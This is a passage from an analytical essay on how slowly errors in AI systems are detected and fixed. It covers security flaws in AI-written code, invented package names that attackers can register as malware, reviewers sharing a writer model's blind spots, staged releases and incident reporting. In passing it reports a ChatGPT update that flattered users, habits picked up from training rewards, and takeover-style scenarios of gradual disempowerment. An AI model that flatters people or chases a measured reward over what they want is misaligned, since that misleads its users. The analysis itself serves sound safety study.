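The lifetimes roughly followed an exponential distribution, so a flaw has about a one in 1,501 chance of being repaired on any given day, however old it is. At that rate, programmers would repair only about 26% of the flaws introduced on a given day within 15 months. Over roughly the same length of time, Claude went from writing a few per cent of Anthropic's code to writing most of it.

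Other estimates differ. GitHub, the largest host of open-source code, reported in its *2020 State of the Octoverse* (2021) that vulnerabilities typically went undetected for four years. It warned that its method probably exaggerated the delay. *The Secret Life of Software Vulnerabilities* found that half of vulnerabilities stayed unrepaired for more than a year. Like the court records of false citations, these studies cover only the flaws that somebody found, so the true average delay is probably longer.

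### Following AI's mistakes over time

Liu and colleagues tracked whether mistakes by AI coding assistants stayed in real projects. They collected 302,579 commits from 6,299 public projects, choosing commits whose records named GitHub Copilot, Claude, Cursor, Gemini or Devin. They ran automatic code checkers on the affected files as they were just before and after each commit to find the problems it had added, then looked for those problems in the latest version of each project. About 9% of the commits had added at least one problem, and 22.7% of the problems they could track were still in the latest version.

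| Time since the problem entered the code | Problems followed | Still in the code |
|---|---|---|
| Under 3 months | 242,793 | 21.3% |
| 3 to 6 months | 111,551 | 28.2% |
| 6 to 9 months | 89,135 | 19.4% |
| Over 9 months | 21,421 | 22.8% |

Nearly the same share of older and newer problems remains, which suggests that programmers remove most problems within weeks and rarely come back to the rest. If they removed problems at a steady rate, a smaller share of the older ones would remain. The comparison is imperfect because the older problems came from earlier versions of the tools. In one project, a maintainer removed an unused variable the next day. In another, a reference to a nonexistent variable, which made a function crash, lasted 42 days. A web request without a time limit, which an AI assistant added in December 2024, was still there when the researchers checked in 2026.

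The 22.7% survival rate can't be compared with the four-year baseline because it covers all the problems, of which about 89% were untidy code that still worked and only 4.7% concerned security. An automatic checker could find every one in seconds, so the rate mostly measures neglect. Liu and colleagues also counted a problem as gone if someone deleted the whole file. When they checked 99 problems by hand, 86% were genuine. They did not compare the results with human-written code, since commits without an AI label may still contain AI's work.

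AI commits removed slightly more untidy code than they added, but they added about 1.5 times as many security problems as they removed.

No study can yet measure the average life of an AI-written vulnerability. If it is near four years, most of those written in 2025 have not been found yet, and the ones already found are the short-lived ones. Wang and colleagues claim that defects in AI-written code last longer when human review is shallow, but they report no survival figures to support this.

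### The same weaknesses from different models

Security flaws are common in tests of AI-written code. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a test in which 45% of samples from AI models failed security checks. Newer and larger models did no better, though that may not hold for the models of late 2026. Liu and colleagues ran checkers on real projects and found a new security problem in 1.7% of AI commits. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first is a share of test samples and the second is a share of commits, many of which are small.

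Different models also appear to make the same mistakes. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026) cites an analysis of about 331,000 C programs written by nine leading models. At least 62% of the programs were vulnerable, and the models differed only marginally and made broadly the same errors. Ghanem attributes this to the models having learned from similar public code, including its mistakes.

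In Liu and colleagues' data, five checker rules accounted for 70% of the security problems. This concentration may be partly due to the checkers, which find only what their rules describe. If it is real, it helps defenders, because a rule written for one copy of a mistake will find the others. Anyone can search a million projects for a known pattern, much as OpenAI searched ChatGPT's answers for goblins.

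### Packages that do not exist

Modern programs rely on *packages*, pieces of ready-made code that programmers download from public registries. The main registries are PyPI for Python and npm for JavaScript. Language models sometimes recommend packages that don't exist, just as they invent court rulings. Anyone can register an unused name, so an attacker can publish a malicious package under it, and programmers who trust the model may install it.

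In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) had 16 models write 576,000 code samples. The average share of recommended packages that did not exist was at least 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source models. The samples contained 205,474 different invented package names.

The researchers took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each ten more times. According to the security company Socket, 43% of the invented names came back every time. *The Package Your Agent Hallucinated Now Exists — and It's Malicious* (2026), from the software blog tianpan.co, reports that 58% came back more than once. Two programmers who ask the same question can therefore easily get the same false name.

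Different models share some of these names too. For *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, Churilov (2026) gave the same kinds of prompt to five newer models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and DeepSeek and collected 199,840 answers. Between 3.6% and 5.0% of the packages they named did not exist, about the same rate as for the commercial models in 2024. The five models had 104 invented names in common. Such names are the exception, since 81% of the invented names in the 2024 experiment each came from only one model.

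Churilov checked every suspicious name against the live registries in two ways and on two days. These checks corrected earlier versions of the paper, which had reported 127 shared names. Most of the names removed came from correct code that refers to a real package by a different name.

So far, few people seem to have registered the invented names. About 1% had an owner within six months. Churilov's list was accidentally public during that time, and the names on it were no more likely to be registered than unpublished ones. But at least 23 of the names that the models suggested had belonged to malicious packages that the registries had since removed, and someone published malware under another name after the experiment.

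An invented package name is easy to detect while nobody has registered it, because the installation fails with an error message. Once somebody registers the name, the installation succeeds. Spracklen and colleagues point out that checking names against a list of existing packages then no longer works. Invented references similarly lose their most obvious warning sign when Google Scholar lists them.

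### How a flaw becomes embedded

Willison's *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations* describes a 2024 test in which the researcher Bar Lanyado published a harmless package under a name that models kept inventing. It had 30,000 downloads in three months, though probably from fewer programmers, since automated systems also download packages. But Spracklen and colleagues note that other software also came to include the test package among its *dependencies*, the packages a program needs to run.

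Dependencies can carry a flaw to people who never used an AI assistant. If a popular package contains a flaw, so does every program built on it, directly or through other packages. Repairing the package helps only the programs whose owners install the new version, as with the faulty formula in Hugging Face's training library. *You Really Shouldn't Roll Your Own Crypto* (2021), a study of encryption software, notes that users often keep running outdated versions even after a major security breach. Alexopoulos and colleagues measure a flaw's lifetime only until the repair enters the project's code, so their figures understate how long users remain exposed.

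Copied code is harder to repair because programmers who paste code from one project into another usually leave no link between them, so fixing the original doesn't fix the copy. Wang and colleagues report that nearly identical insecure passages recur in unrelated projects and attribute this to the projects' use of the same models. Ordinary copying would produce the same pattern, and their detector can't reliably tell copied code from model-written code.

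Later models can also learn from flawed code, just as models learned the nonsense phrase "vegetative electron microscopy" from scanned pages. Liu and colleagues cite GitHub's count of more than 1.1 million public projects that used AI coding tools between 2024 and 2025. A weakness that today's assistants write into those projects may reappear in code that the next generation suggests, though how often this happens is unknown.

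### The stock of undiscovered flaws

When the number of flaws in a codebase is steady, it equals the rate at which programmers introduce flaws multiplied by the average time a flaw lasts. If a company introduces one vulnerability a day and vulnerabilities last 1,501 days on average, its code contains about 1,500 at any time. The calculation uses the mean because the median, 1,078 days, gives too little weight to flaws that last a decade. Most of the 1,500 are undiscovered, since repairs are quick by comparison. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) found a median of 34 days to create a patch, the code that repairs a flaw.

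Suppose AI doubles the company's code output and the new code is as safe as the old. The company now introduces two flaws a day, and the stock of unrepaired flaws rises toward about 3,000. The rise is slow because each flaw still has only a one in 1,501 chance of being repaired each day. After a year the stock is about 1,825.

During that year the company introduces 730 flaws, twice as many as the year before, but repairs only about 406, up from 365. A manager tracking repairs would see an 11% rise, which could pass for normal variation. To keep the number of unrepaired flaws at 1,500, the company would have to halve the average life of a flaw to about 750 days, roughly what Chromium achieves. If AI's code were also less safe than the programmers' own, that average would have to fall further.

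### AI systems that find old flaws

AI may also shorten the average life of a security flaw. In 2026 AI systems found many flaws that had been in widely used software for years. In the 2025 AI Cyber Challenge, run by the American defence research agency DARPA, organisers planted 63 flaws in real open-source software and barred people from helping the competing systems. By Ghanem's account, the finalists' systems found 54 of the 63, along with 18 real flaws that were previously unknown. The work was cheap, at an average of about $152 per task.

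If tools like these cut the average life of a flaw to 90 days, even a company that introduced five flaws a day would have a stock of only 450, less than a third of the original 1,500. On those numbers, software would be safer with both AI-written code and AI-run searches than it was before either existed.

Earlier tools give some reason for caution. *Fuzzers*, programs that test software by feeding it huge numbers of unusual inputs, came into wide use in the 2010s, but Alexopoulos and colleagues found no significant fall in the lifetimes of the memory flaws that fuzzers are good at finding.

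The average age of flaws at repair can also mislead during a clean-up. When a new tool uncovers flaws from fifteen years ago, this average rises even though the software is getting safer. Alexopoulos and colleagues considered this explanation for the rise they measured, about 43 days a year, but rejected it because a clean-up of old flaws should gradually change the shape of the distribution of ages, which had stayed the same. Anyone judging whether AI searches are working in 2027 will need the same check, because the average could rise whether or not they are.

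### Patching cannot keep up automatically

AI finds security flaws more reliably than it fixes them. In the DARPA competition, the systems produced accepted patches for 68% of the planted flaws they found, or about 37 of the 63 that were planted. They also patched 11 of the 18 real flaws.

People also take time to fix known flaws. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,094 vulnerabilities, 26.4% of which still had no patch 30 days after public disclosure. It also cites a study of 1,396 reports about Python packages, in which maintainers dealt with 41% only after disclosure, with a median delay of two months. Attackers can read disclosures too, so a flaw may be more dangerous during this delay than in the years when nobody knew of it.

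When detection takes four years, a month of patching adds little to the time a flaw stays open. If AI cuts detection to 30 days and patching still takes 34, more than half of the remaining flaws will have been found but not repaired. A sudden wave of discoveries lengthens the wait for repairs. If an AI search reports 1,500 old flaws to a project whose volunteers can repair 60 a month, the last repair comes 25 months later, even if no new flaws arrive. Many open-source projects would have to decide which reports to leave waiting.

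### Reviewers with the writer's blind spots

When one AI model writes code and another reviews it, some flaws may get past both. Ghanem calculates the rate at which this happens as the writer's average flaw rate times the reviewer's average miss rate, plus the covariance of the two rates. The covariance is positive when the models tend to fail on the same tasks.

Suppose one AI model writes code and another reviews it, and 80% of tasks are easy. On easy tasks, the writer makes a flaw 5% of the time and the reviewer would miss it 10% of the time. On the other 20%, the writer makes a flaw 30% of the time and the reviewer would miss it 60% of the time. Across all tasks, the writer makes a flaw 10% of the time and the reviewer would miss it 20% of the time, so if their failures were independent, flaws would get through in 2% of tasks. The actual share is 0.8 × 0.05 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.60,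 or 4%, which is twice as high even though neither model influenced the other.

Human teams have this problem as well, because some tasks are hard for everyone. Ghanem argues that it gets worse when writer and reviewer learned from the same code, because the reviewer will see the same patterns as normal. Choosing a reviewer from another company may not help much, just as the AI judges made the same errors regardless of who built them. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured the full claim across models that write, defend and test software.

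Conventional checkers and mathematical proofs don't learn from examples, so they don't share a model's blind spots, but they cover only certain kinds of flaw. Human reviewers have different habits from a model, but their time is limited. Liu and colleagues describe an Anthropic project in which Claude added nearly 500,000 lines of code in a few weeks. A person reading 400 lines an hour would need about 1,250 hours, or 31 working weeks, to review it.

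A company can test its reviewer before relying on it. Ghanem proposes giving the reviewer two sets of flawed code, one with the writer's mistakes and one with flaws from an independent source, and comparing what share of the flaws it misses in each. In the example above, the reviewer would miss 40% of the writer's flaws and 20% of the others. Equal miss rates would mean the reviewer's failures are independent of the writer's, at least for the kinds of flaw tested.

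## What the cases show side by side

ChatGPT users took about a day to notice that an update had made the model flatter them. Before AI wrote much of their code, programmers took about four years on average to find and repair a security flaw. The table lists the errors from the earlier sections, starting with those that people noticed within weeks. "Unknown" means that nobody has published a date. For the two hospital algorithms, first notice is the date researchers published their findings, so the researchers knew somewhat earlier.

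| Error | Introduced | Spread | First notice | Cause found | Correction | Residue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering ChatGPT update | 24–25 April 2025 | Step release, 500 million weekly users | 25–27 April 2025 | Published 2 May 2025 | 28–29 April 2025 | Milder flattery in the restored version |
| Claude requests sent to the wrong servers | 5 August 2025 | Step release, 0.8% to 16% of Sonnet 4 requests | Probably early August 2025 | By 4 September 2025 | 4–18 September 2025 | Unknown |
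| Forgetful Claude Code | 26 March 2026 | Step release | Unknown, within about a week | By 10 April 2026 | 10 April 2026 | Unknown |
| False citations in *Mata v. Avianca* | 1 March 2023 | One filing, though many models invent cases | 15 March 2023 | 25 May 2023 | None in the model | Same mistake in later lawsuits |
| Waymo taxis passing school buses | 20 August 2025, most cars by mid-September | Step release, about 3,000 cars | September 2025 | October 2025 | 5–17 November 2025 | Violations with other causes |
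| Sepsis alarm | June 2017 or earlier | Gradual, hundreds of hospitals | June 2021 | June 2021 | November 2022 | Over 100 organisations on the old version in August 2025 |
| Cost as a stand-in for medical need | Unknown, by 2013 | Unknown | October 2019 | October 2019 | Unknown | Unknown |
| Security flaws in AI-written code | Continuous | Gradual adoption, then copying | Unknown, about four years to repair before AI | Flaw by flaw | Flaw by flaw | Copies and outdated versions |
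| Goblins in OpenAI's models | November 2025 or earlier | From model to model | November 2025 | March to April 2026 | Reward removed by late April 2026, effect unknown | Habit in GPT-5.5 |
| "Vegetative electron microscopy" | Unknown, in models since GPT-3 | Copying | November 2022 | April 2025 | None across all models | Web collections, models and papers |
| Invented references in papers | From 2023 | Gradual adoption, then copying | Unknown for most | Unknown for most | Rare | 85% of those in preprints survive publication |
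| Reasoning exposed to Anthropic's reward code | Unknown, by February 2026 | Three models, about 8% of training episodes in one | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | The trained models, perhaps their successors |
| Wrong average in Hugging Face's library | Unknown | Copies of the library | Unknown | Unknown | Fixed, date unknown | Old copies and trained models |

### Which features go with short delays

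Eight of these errors allow at least a rough estimate of the detection delay. People noticed five within weeks: the flattering update, the two Claude faults, the false citations and the school-bus violations. The sepsis alarm, the cost algorithm and the average security flaw took years to detect, though the figure for security flaws predates AI and includes repair time.

An ordinary user or bystander could see the error in four of the five quick cases but in none of the slow ones. If visibility made no difference, a split this lopsided would occur by chance about one time in 14. The effect of visibility is also hard to separate from that of central control, because in those four cases a single company ran every copy of the system and there was an obvious place to complain.

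An error can also be visible without anyone recognising it. Any reader of a paper could see the words "vegetative electron microscopy", but only someone who knew the subject could tell that they were nonsense. One publisher even defended them. The *Mata* citations looked genuine, yet Avianca's lawyers caught them in two weeks because they had a motive to look them up.

A motive to check does not always get errors found or reported, either. Mississippi's lawyers had good reason to attack Judge Wingate's order, but a false citation stayed in the corrected version until the appeal, up to 15 months later. The people with the strongest motive to look for security flaws are often attackers, who have no interest in reporting them. In *Mata*, the lawyers who knew the cause had a motive to keep quiet.

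A short outcome delay does not guarantee fast detection, and the sepsis alarm is the clearest example. Patients who develop sepsis usually do so within days of a score, and the Michigan hospital saw enough cases in a week to expose the fault. Detection still took four years, hundreds of times longer than the outcome delay, because nobody was tallying the results.

Whether an unaffected group existed had little to do with how soon people noticed an error. The flattering update reached almost everyone, and users compared it with the version they remembered from the week before. The Claude server fault left most requests untouched, which made the complaints look contradictory and probably slowed recognition. Comparison with unaffected cases was more useful for establishing the cause. Zhao and colleagues could attribute the rise in missing references to language models largely because they knew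 the rate before ChatGPT. Anthropic has no such baseline for the exposed reasoning in Mythos Preview.

Errors are corrected faster when one party can withdraw the system, but it is less clear that they are detected faster. OpenAI replaced the flattering update in about a day, and Waymo updated its fleet in 12 days. Each hospital had to install Epic's revised model itself, and two and a half years after its release only a minority had chosen it. But OpenAI also controlled every copy of the models that mentioned goblins, and the habit still reached GPT-5.5 because its training had begun before anyone knew the cause. Waymo's taxis also kept passing buses after every car had the fix.

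Thirteen errors can only suggest patterns. They are also errors that somebody found and wrote about, so the ones that have lasted longest are missing.

### A dataset of public incidents

Besides describing the training-library fault, Bajaj collected 36 real incidents from court documents, regulatory filings, company reports and the press, and added 14 composite incidents made up to fill gaps. Of the 36 real incidents, 19 (53%) were "silent", meaning that no monitoring alert fired and people found the problem through an audit, a manual review or a user's complaint.

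| Type of failure | Real incidents | Silent | Median time to detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure, such as overloaded servers | 4 | 0% | 2 hours |
| Integration, such as outdated documents fed to a model | 10 | 40% | 48 hours |
| Safety and compliance, such as invented legal citations | 13 | 62% | 72 hours |
| Model drift, a change in behaviour the customer did not make | 4 | 50% | 120 hours |
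| Evaluation, such as misleading tests | 5 | 100% | 720 hours |

The ordering is plausible, since a crashed server returns an error message while a misleading test returns a good score. But the 53% figure partly reflects how the categories are defined. Bajaj defines evaluation failures as failures of the measuring system itself, so all five were bound to be silent. Without them, the share is 14 of 31, or 45%. Silent failures can also be noticed quickly. ChatGPT's flattery would count as silent because users caught it and no alert did, and so would a 2023 change in GPT-4 that developers reported on forums after about a week.

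Bajaj labelled the incidents alone. A second engineer independently sorted 20 of them by type and agreed with Bajaj on every one, but this check did not cover the judgements about silence or the detection times. The medians for infrastructure and evaluation are based on four and five incidents, so one or two different judgements could change them substantially.

The published table also seems to count made-up cases as real ones. It gives the share of severe incidents among real infrastructure cases as 71%, which is impossible with four incidents but matches five out of seven, the total when three made-up composites are included. If the medians include the composites too, the 2-hour figure is partly based on made-up cases.

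Bajaj also claims that detection times for infrastructure and evaluation failures differ by six orders of magnitude, or a factor of a million. The medians differ by a factor of 360, which is about two and a half orders. Even the full scale for detection times, from 0.1 hours to more than 1,000, covers only about four orders.

Severe incidents are more likely to appear in court records and regulatory filings, and Bajaj acknowledges that finance and law are overrepresented. The collection also draws on the inquiry into Horizon, the British Post Office's accounting system, whose undetected errors led to more than 700 wrongful prosecutions, but Horizon was conventional software. The 53% is therefore best read as a description of 36 well-known failures, not as an estimate of how often AI errors escape monitoring.

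Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu (2025), in *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services*, studied Microsoft's internal records of 156 high-severity incidents from April to June 2025 in its systems for running language models. Automated monitoring detected about 74% of them, and about 96% affected only one endpoint, an access point to the service. About three-quarters produced the same generic server error. These incidents resemble Bajaj's infrastructure class and support the view that such failures are noticed quickly. But the records include only incidents that a person or system noticed, so 74% overstates the share of all errors that monitoring detects.

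*FailureAtlas* (2026), a catalogue of faults in systems that run language models for several providers, describes failures that those records miss. A server can report success while it drops part of a conversation or substitutes a cheaper model. Monitors that check only error codes and response times do not detect these faults, and users notice a vague decline in quality.

The most detailed evidence on such failures comes from *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026), which documents 22 of them in one personal-assistant system over eight weeks. The system's 4,286 automatic tests kept passing during most of the failures. The failures lasted from 13 hours to 60 days, and a person reading the output caught about 70% of them. Detection took ten to a hundred times as long as repair.

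In one case, a malformed character caused a request to fail, and the program stored the error messages in place of the news a language model was meant to analyze. The model wrote a confident analysis of a "Hugging Face platform crisis", which the system sent to the user as a routine digest. In the 60-day case, the operating system blocked both a backup and the tools Wu was using to investigate it. The tools returned empty results, which the system recorded as normal.

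Wu also checked 15 incidents against the system's audit. The original audit would not have fully caught any of them, while the checks added afterwards would at least partly block repeats of 13. Wu chose only silent failures and classified them with help from the AI assistant that had co-built the system, so the 70% doesn't apply to failures generally. It does fit the main table, where people looking at outputs were the first to notice most of the errors.

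### Does AI spread slowly enough?

If organisations adopt AI slowly, errors have time to surface while few decisions depend on them. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor defend the premise of slow adoption in *AI as Normal Technology*, and expect AI's transformative effects to unfold over decades. According to a summary by Harvard's Berkman Klein Center (2025), they distinguish between AI methods, the applications built on them and the adoption of those applications. A new method can appear overnight, but a hospital or a bank still has to buy a product, fit it to its records and change how its staff work.

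The figures usually cited to show that AI is spreading faster than earlier technologies measure only how many people use it. Bengio and colleagues report that people have adopted AI faster than they adopted the personal computer, and that over half the population uses it in some countries, though adoption probably remains below 10% in much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. In these figures, as in the count of 700 million weekly users, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe once a week counts the same as a company that has handed it a whole department's work.

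Deep use is harder to measure, and the evidence in the earlier sections is mixed on how quickly it spreads. Epic's sepsis model took about four years to reach 170 customers, even though it came with software that hospitals already had. At Anthropic, Claude's share of merged code rose from a few per cent to more than 80% in about 15 months. Hospitals are probably more like the typical organisation than Anthropic is, since Anthropic builds Claude.

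Slow adoption can greatly reduce the damage from a delayed discovery. With a 180-day outcome delay and a one in 1,000 chance of recognition per use, the first section's formula gives 64,000 affected uses if use doubles every month and about 1,400 if it doubles every year.

There are two reasons not to rely on this. First, a step release skips adoption altogether. Narayanan's argument concerns how long organisations take to start depending on a system, but once they do, an update can change all their results in a day. Second, slow organisations are also slow to accept corrections, as hospitals were with the second version of the sepsis model.

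*AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, accepts that impacts may arrive gradually at first but argues that this would not make AI comparable with past technologies. The objection is fair but limited. A slow first decade would not rule out a fast second one, and the use of AI in Anthropic's code shows how quickly deep use can grow where there are few obstacles.

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, raises a different concern in *What failure looks like*, which slow adoption does not address. He argues that machine learning will make people much better at getting what they can measure, and that this could lead to a "slow-rolling catastrophe". Kulveit and colleagues' *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) likewise describes people losing influence over the economy, culture and government in small steps, with no single event that would raise an alarm.

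Small versions of Christiano's mechanism have already occurred, in the hospital algorithm that predicted cost and in OpenAI's use of thumbs-up ratings. In each case the system did better on what was measured and worse on what people wanted.

*Critiquing "What failure looks like"*, a forum post, questions whether the failure Christiano describes is likely enough on a large scale to worry about. People and institutions already pursue easily measured goals at the expense of others, so his argument requires machine learning to make this imbalance considerably worse, and the post disputes that step. It does not treat any of its objections as decisive.

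The hospital algorithm case supports both sides. Researchers found the algorithm's bias and a way to reduce it, so a harm that nobody is measuring can later be measured. But doing so took years and unusual access to records.

The speed of adoption therefore matters less than whether someone measures the results independently of the system. Slow adoption of the sepsis model left time to find the error but did not prompt anyone to look for it.

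### One shared system or many different ones?

Critics call a field in which everyone uses the same algorithm an *algorithmic monoculture*, by analogy with a farm that plants a single crop and can lose all of it to one disease. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) examine the arguments against monoculture, mainly in hiring, and find them weaker than most critics suppose.

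The best-known objection to shared hiring algorithms is that a person rejected by one firm's algorithm will be rejected everywhere. Hedden and Raghavan reply that if 100 people apply for 90 jobs, ten will be left without one whether the firms share an algorithm or use 90 different ones. With a shared algorithm, the first firm hires its favourite and the next hires the runner-up. In Kim and colleagues' simulation, shared models left about 20% of applicants without interviews. That does not contradict Hedden and Raghavan, because the same people can get many of the interviews while the number of jobs stays the same.

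A shared algorithm may still reject the wrong applicants. Hedden and Raghavan accept that if one algorithm is only as good as each of the many it replaces, the many will tend to do better together, since a good applicant whom one firm underrates can impress another. Averaging the many algorithms' scores into one shared score removes this disadvantage. In their simulations with 1,000 candidates, this pooled algorithm chose slightly better people than separate algorithms did, and its lead over an ordinary shared algorithm was larger. Pooling may be impractical, because someone has to collect all the separate judgements first.

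Their argument about exploration matters more for detecting errors. A system that always picks what currently looks best can drop a good option after a few unlucky results and then gather no more evidence about it. If the chance of this is 20%, three independent systems would all drop the same good option only 0.8% of the time, and any system that kept it would produce evidence that the others were wrong. Hedden and Raghavan prove a general version of this for long enough periods. In their simulations, more independent groups made fewer such mistakes.

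They also give reasons why the gap may be smaller in practice. Companies such as Google and Netflix deliberately show some results that look second-best, and people do not always follow recommendations. Independent systems are also scarce, as the tests of AI judges showed, so a company that buys from three suppliers gets much less variety than three independent systems would provide.

Hedden and Raghavan suggest that a single algorithm can make discrimination easier to detect and remove, because the results follow directly from one ranking. With many algorithms, an unfair pattern may come from how they interact, and no single owner is responsible for it.

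We can compare the two arrangements with the first section's arithmetic. Suppose a shared system handles 10,000 uses a day and has a one in ten chance of containing a serious fault. With a 30-day outcome delay, a fault affects about 301,000 uses before anyone recognises it, so the average, counting the cases with no fault, is about 30,100. If ten independent systems each handle a tenth of those uses and each has a one in ten chance of a serious fault, a faulty system affects about 31,000 uses. On average one of the ten is faulty, so the average total is also about 31,000.

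The averages are almost the same, but the risks differ. The shared system has a 90% chance of causing no trouble and a 10% chance of causing a very large problem. With ten systems, there is a 65% chance of at least one fault, but a typical fault reaches only a tenth of users. Many systems are safer if damage grows faster than the number of people affected, for example because hospitals that all make the same mistake can't correct one another.

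Two delays can upset this balance. When everyone uses the same system, people may take longer to notice a subtle fault because there is no unaffected group for comparison. Another 30 days would raise the shared system's average to about 60,100. When ten suppliers each have to find and repair their own faults, the repairs may take longer, and another 30 days would raise the average to 61,000. A shared system is therefore better on average when the repair reaches everyone at once and saves more time than the lack of a comparison group adds.

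Waymo's fleet is close to the favourable case, since bystanders could see the violations and the company could update every car. The sepsis alarm was a worse case, because all customers shared the fault but each had to install the correction separately. The nonsense microscopy phrase is worse still, because nobody can repair all the models that learned it.

Hedden and Raghavan leave medicine and criminal justice to future work, and their strongest argument does not apply to either. When an algorithm wrongly rejects a job applicant, someone else gets the job, but no other patient gains when every hospital's software misses the same disease.

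## Releasing in stages, withdrawing and reporting

A developer can choose how many people get a new version on the first day and keep the means to withdraw it, but it cannot choose how visible a fault will be. Lawmakers in Europe, California and New York have also set deadlines for reporting serious failures. The earlier cases give some idea of how much each measure can achieve.

### What a small first stage saves

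Suppose a tool makes 100,000 decisions a day, each outcome takes 90 days to appear, and a new version raises the rate of bad outcomes from 5% to 6%. By the formula in the first section, detecting an increase of that size takes about 7,000 cases.

If the new version makes every decision from the start, it handles 7,000 cases in less than two hours, but their outcomes arrive 90 days later. By then it has made about 9 million decisions, and the fault has caused about 90,000 extra bad outcomes. If the developer gives it only 1% of decisions, it takes seven days to handle 7,000 cases, and the last of their outcomes arrives after 97 days. By then it has made about 97,000 decisions, and the fault has caused about 970 extra bad outcomes.

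| Share of decisions in the first stage | Days until the fault shows | Decisions by the faulty version | Decisions that miss the benefit if the version is sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 90 | 9.0 million | 0 |
| 10% | 91 | 907,000 | 8.2 million |
| 1% | 97 | 97,000 | 9.6 million |
| 0.1% | 160 | 16,000 | 16 million |

The stage reduces spread during the detection delay but does not shorten the delay, and a very small stage lengthens it. It also leaves 99% of decisions with the old version, so the developer can see the normal rate of bad outcomes in the same weeks. The developer could end the stage on day seven, go back to the old version everywhere and wait for the outcomes. By day 97 it would have learned as much as if the stage had continued, with only 7,000 decisions affected.

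The last column of the table shows the drawback of releasing in stages. If one new version in ten has such a fault, the 1% stage is worthwhile only if a faulty decision does nearly ten times as much harm as a sound one does good. If a medical tool would harm as many patients when faulty as it would save when sound, staging its releases would lead to more deaths on average unless more than half of its new versions were faulty. Stages make more sense when the harm is much larger than the gain or hard to reverse.

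Long outcome delays weaken staged release further. If a loan can fail in its fifth year, a stage that waits for every outcome lasts five years. Even a 90-day stage is long in this industry. At OpenAI's recent pace, two newer versions would be out before the first outcomes came in, and a rival that skips the stage can sell the same improvement three months earlier. Companies under that pressure tend to track quicker measures such as user ratings, which let the flattering ChatGPT update pass its A/B test.

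A small stage can also miss faults that are rare or need particular conditions. If a fault injures someone once in a million decisions, a stage of 97,000 decisions has about a 9% chance of including at least one injury. Waymo's faulty release took weeks to reach most of its taxis, much like a staged release, but the first known violation came after it had reached them. A trial during the school holidays would have missed the fault because the taxis would not have met school buses.

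Hospitals can test a new tool more safely by hiding its scores from clinicians during the trial, as Mass General Brigham did. A silent trial can cover every case from the first day, because the hospital only has to compare the scores with what happened later. Developers cannot test chatbots this way for faults like flattery, because people can react only to answers they have read.

### Anthropic's stages for Claude Code

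The bug that cleared the model's old reasoning was one of three changes that made Anthropic's programming assistant worse in the spring of 2026. On 4 March the company lowered the default amount of reasoning to shorten waiting times, and reversed this on 7 April after complaints. On 16 April it added an instruction to keep final answers under 100 words unless the task needed more, and withdrew it four days later.

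Anthropic had tested the instruction for several weeks without seeing a decline. A broader set of tests, run during the investigation, showed a 3% drop. If that means the pass rate fell from 80% to 77%, detecting it takes about 2,500 test questions by the formula from the first section, though fewer are enough if both versions answer the same ones. A test set of a few hundred questions could easily miss such a drop.

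Trying changes on employees first did not help much either, because, as InfoQ (2026) reports, Anthropic's staff were using different builds from the public. The company says more of them will now use the public version. It has also promised gradual rollouts and *soak periods* for any change that might make the model less capable. During a soak period, the company runs the change under observation for a while before treating it as safe. Its account includes no results from these measures.

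Staged releases can make the cause of a fault harder to find. The three changes reached different groups of users at different times, so together they looked like a broad and inconsistent decline. A company with five changes in progress, each given to a random tenth of users, has 32 combinations in use at once. Engineers can separate the effects only if they record which changes were active for each answer.

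A limited release also doesn't help users detect faults that leave no sign in the output. For example, the selected customers who first received Claude Mythos Preview could not have seen that the reward code had read the model's reasoning.

### Which versions a developer can take back

The European Union's AI Act distinguishes a *withdrawal*, which keeps a system from reaching new users, from a *recall*, which returns it to the provider, takes it out of service or disables it. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which marks this year's changes to the law, includes both definitions.

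A developer can do both in one step with a hosted model, which runs on the company's own servers, as OpenAI did with the flattering update. With an *open-weight* model, whose weights anyone can download and run, the developer can remove the download page but cannot disable copies people have already downloaded. Some users will have adapted the model to their own tasks, and those versions may have the same fault. A corrected version helps only the people who install it, as with the wrong average in Hugging Face's library. The AI Act also exempts free and open-source systems unless they are high-risk or fall under its rules on banned practices and transparency.

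Some customers of hosted models also stay on old versions so that their own products don't change without warning. This protects them from bad updates. For example, a developer who stayed on the November 2024 version of GPT-4o never received the flattering version. But staying on an old version also cuts customers off from corrections.

Suppose the maker of the tool that makes 100,000 decisions a day issues a corrected version, but 5% of its use stays on the faulty one. That 5% produces 1.8 million faulty decisions a year, so after five years it has produced as many as the full release did before anyone noticed. If every customer eventually switches, but only a fifth of those remaining do so each month, the faulty version makes another 15 million decisions. Hospitals replaced the first version of Epic's sepsis model much more slowly than that.

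A developer can set a date on which old versions stop working. But a forced switch is itself a step release, and it takes away a version that some people prefer, as OpenAI found when it replaced GPT-4o.

Rolling back also requires an earlier version without the fault. Anyone who had switched from Mythos Preview back to Opus 4.6 because of the exposed reasoning would have got a model trained with the same error.

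### Who must report, and how fast

Article 73 of the AI Act requires providers of *high-risk* systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, to report *serious incidents*. The Act defines these as incidents that directly or indirectly lead to a death or serious damage to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious damage to property or the environment.

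Article 55 covers *general-purpose models with systemic risk*, roughly the most capable models with the widest reach. Their providers must report serious incidents "without undue delay". A code of practice from the European Commission (2025) sets fixed reporting deadlines for the companies that sign it.

Two American states, California (SB 53) and New York (the RAISE Act), have laws for *frontier developers*, which train models using more than 10^26 calculations. Both laws use this threshold, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, and New York's reporting duty applies regardless of the developer's revenue. The table sets out all four rules.

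| Rule | Who reports to whom | Usual deadline | Shorter deadlines | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
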